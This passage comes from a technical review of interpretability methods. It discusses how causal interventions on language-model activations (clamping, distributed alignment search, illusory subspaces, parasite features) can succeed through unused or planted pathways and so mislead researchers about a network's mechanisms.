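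Some of clamping's success comes from how the cases were labeled, which was by switching the planted units off. When those units are new, their normal range is just zero, so clamping them does almost the same thing. Liu and Chen treat those results as a sanity check. The real test is the version with 128 neurons, where clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Every neuron there is already within its normal range, so there is little to clamp. The disc example has the same problem, since each coordinate of the hybrid is normal and only their combination is abnormal.

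In most cases it helped to first move each later layer's activations towards the 30 most similar ordinary activations, which raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, the score reached only 0.48, and none of the methods reliably beat guessing. Clamping also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another token.

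### Are there hidden pathways in ordinary models?

Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the same four models without planted pathways and counted the successful interventions with an HPC above 1. For standard interventions, such as replacing a token's whole vector or adding an average difference, the rate was at most 0.8 percent for every model and task.

They also tried to produce wrong-route successes with distributed alignment search (DAS). This method uses gradient descent to find a direction in a layer's activations where replacing one input's value with another's gives the answer the experimenter predicted. They excluded the direction the search would normally find, along with one or more of the directions in which the activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, when they excluded only one of these high-variance directions, the search still produced 2,232 successes, but none had an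 HPC above 1. The information the model uses probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task had an HPC above 1 with one main direction excluded. All of these successes came from interventions at the last token of the prompt that pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range. They are only candidates for success by a route the network does not normally use, because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

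The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are evidence only against hidden pathways that show up in single neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80 to 94 percent of the interventions that succeeded through such a pathway, but at most 2.6 percent of those that succeeded through a pathway that depended on combinations of neurons. Pathways that depend on combinations could therefore be common in GPT-2 or Pythia even if the measured rate is near zero.

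### The dispute over illusory subspaces

Two years before Grant and colleagues, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, described a specific way for a learned direction to mislead. Patching along a direction *v* of length 1 changes only the part of the state that lies along it:

$$h^{\text{patched}}=h+\big((h'-h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" gives an example in which a network copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units, with *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*) and *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, the second is connected to the output but is always zero, and the third transmits the input. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on an input of 1 and patches in the activation from an input of 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden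 state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, just as if the experimenter had patched the third unit. This happens because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and patching along the shared direction adds part of that difference to the second unit.

Makelov and colleagues argue that MLP blocks provide many opportunities for such interventions. In GPT-2 small, a block's 3,072 neurons feed into 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output. They used DAS on the name task to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They first searched the neurons of an MLP block that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, then the token's vector just after that block.

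| Values replaced | Fall in the margin | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect on the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the token's vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the Name Movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the token's vector still worked after its ignored part was removed, but the MLP direction did not. Replacing all the MLP neurons also replaces everything along the learned direction, yet it slightly strengthened the original answer.

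Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions the next layer ignores, and that a direction that faithfully represents something may well have a component there. They show this with the third unit of the toy network. Removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 percent of the effect survives, so the unit would fail the test even though it carries the signal.

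This figure holds only if the shortened direction is not rescaled to length 1. The original experiments did rescale it, and doing so here makes the patch give exactly 5, so the third unit passes. The reply predicts the opposite in a footnote, that rescaling would weaken the effect further. But the toy example still doesn't support the test, because the misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, more than the correct one does. The toy network has only one output, so all directions that still affect it after trimming become the same direction. The test can be informative in GPT-2 because an MLP block there has 768 outputs.

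Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of answers in a model that solves more than 90 percent of the prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already responded to this objection. They argued that several components contribute to the answer in this task, so one that removes almost half of the margin is significant even if it rarely flips the answer alone. A second experiment, on factual recall, is more open to criticism. The search found a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to change "Paris" to "Rome", and the researchers tested each direction on the pair used to find it. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer.

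When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they found, as Makelov and colleagues had, that the token's vector carries the position of the names and that the MLP neurons carry hardly any of it. The two groups disagree about whether 46.7 percent is a false positive or a low score. The most useful evidence probably comes from comparing a patch along one direction with a patch of the whole block. If patching one direction has a large effect and patching the whole block has none, then either two parts of the block normally cancel or the patch has created an effect that was not there before. Makelov and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, partly because they could find such directions even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

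### Parasite features

This kind of mistake can occur without dormant directions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search can join two directions that a model uses, or could use, for unrelated purposes.

One thought experiment takes a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects and adds one neuron, which is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. The experiment then tests the absurd hypothesis that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

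Let *g* be the value of the gender neuron and *n* the value along the direction that controls the verb. The model outputs "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when *n* is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (*g*, *n*) = (−1, −0.5), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5). Patching from the second sentence into the first, along the direction halfway between the *g* and *n* axes, adds 1 to both coordinates. This gives (0, 0.5), so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The intervention seems to confirm the hypothesis even though gender has no influence on the verb in this model.

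Sutter and colleagues call the combination a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create one if one direction separates the inputs into two sufficiently tight groups and another controls the output, even if the two directions have no causal relationship. The model can use both directions on ordinary inputs, so the patched state may be one that often occurs, but with other sentences. Checking whether a state or a later neuron's activation is unusual may then fail to detect the parasite feature.

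Both main experiments needed a slightly more flexible search than standard DAS, which only rotates the activations. The modified search also stretches or skews two of the rotated dimensions. In Pythia-1b, it found a direction through which the subject's gender strongly affected the choice between singular and plural verbs.

The second case is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a model might compute a "carry the one" variable from the last digits. If it does, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Standard DAS had failed to find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the more flexible search found a direction where this replacement produced the predicted answers.

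To see what the search had found, Sutter and colleagues moved prompts to points across the two flexible dimensions and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by ten. For a real verb-number feature, by contrast, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. The researchers could also make the same carry information change the answer by amounts other than ten, so the direction is probably not part of how the model adds.

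Removing the two dimensions lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.12 percent after removing two random dimensions. The model can evidently add accurately without them, although other components could be compensating for their loss. Llama may still represent a carry variable in a form that this search cannot find.

### Fixed channels and optimised directions

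A successful intervention is weaker evidence of how a network works when the search for it had more freedom. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove an extreme version of this. If a researcher may transform a network's activations in any reversible way before swapping values, she can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that every answer is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough neurons in a suitable order. The researcher can then choose a transformation that rearranges the internal states so that each swap produces a state that gives the required answer.

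The proof shows only that such a transformation exists, and the transformation is a kind of extreme overfitting. But the researchers also trained flexible transformations that worked on new examples. On the name task, these reached 100 percent accuracy in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. Linear transformations came close only in a fully trained model. Restricting the search to linear directions therefore gives some protection, though the parasite features show that it isn't enough.

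Liu and Chen measured how readily DAS, an ordinary linear search, exploits a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, in models with planted pathways that were visible in single neurons, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes got most of their margin from those pathways. On the verb task, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7 percent in GPT-2 but 17 to 76 percent in the larger models. Gradient descent moves toward whatever changes the answer most easily, and an unused pathway may do that more easily than the real mechanism.

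Keeping the search close to ordinary states can help, depending on where one measures closeness. Grant and colleagues penalised unusual states at the point of intervention, which brought the altered states closer to ordinary ones without losing accuracy. This may not remove interventions that succeed by the wrong route, since their states can also lie very close to ordinary ones. Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in the later layers. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied mostly on planted pathways from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent, while the overall success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. But when they barred the search from the model's real signal, at least 92 percent of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

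Fixed channels carry a smaller risk than learned directions because no optimiser chooses how to combine them. The first layer of ResNet-20 has only 560 possible triples of channels, whereas a learned direction in an MLP block can give each of thousands of neurons any weight. Picking the worst triple is still a search, so it could favour a hybrid of clean and adversarial channels that happens to open a pathway the network does not normally use. But Auto-PGD optimised its changes for a run in which every channel is adversarial, so the attack does not favour pathways that open only in the hybrid. If an experimenter instead searched for a perturbation that breaks the network through one channel while the others stay clean, she would be optimising the hybrid itself, and a success would need the same checks as a learned direction.
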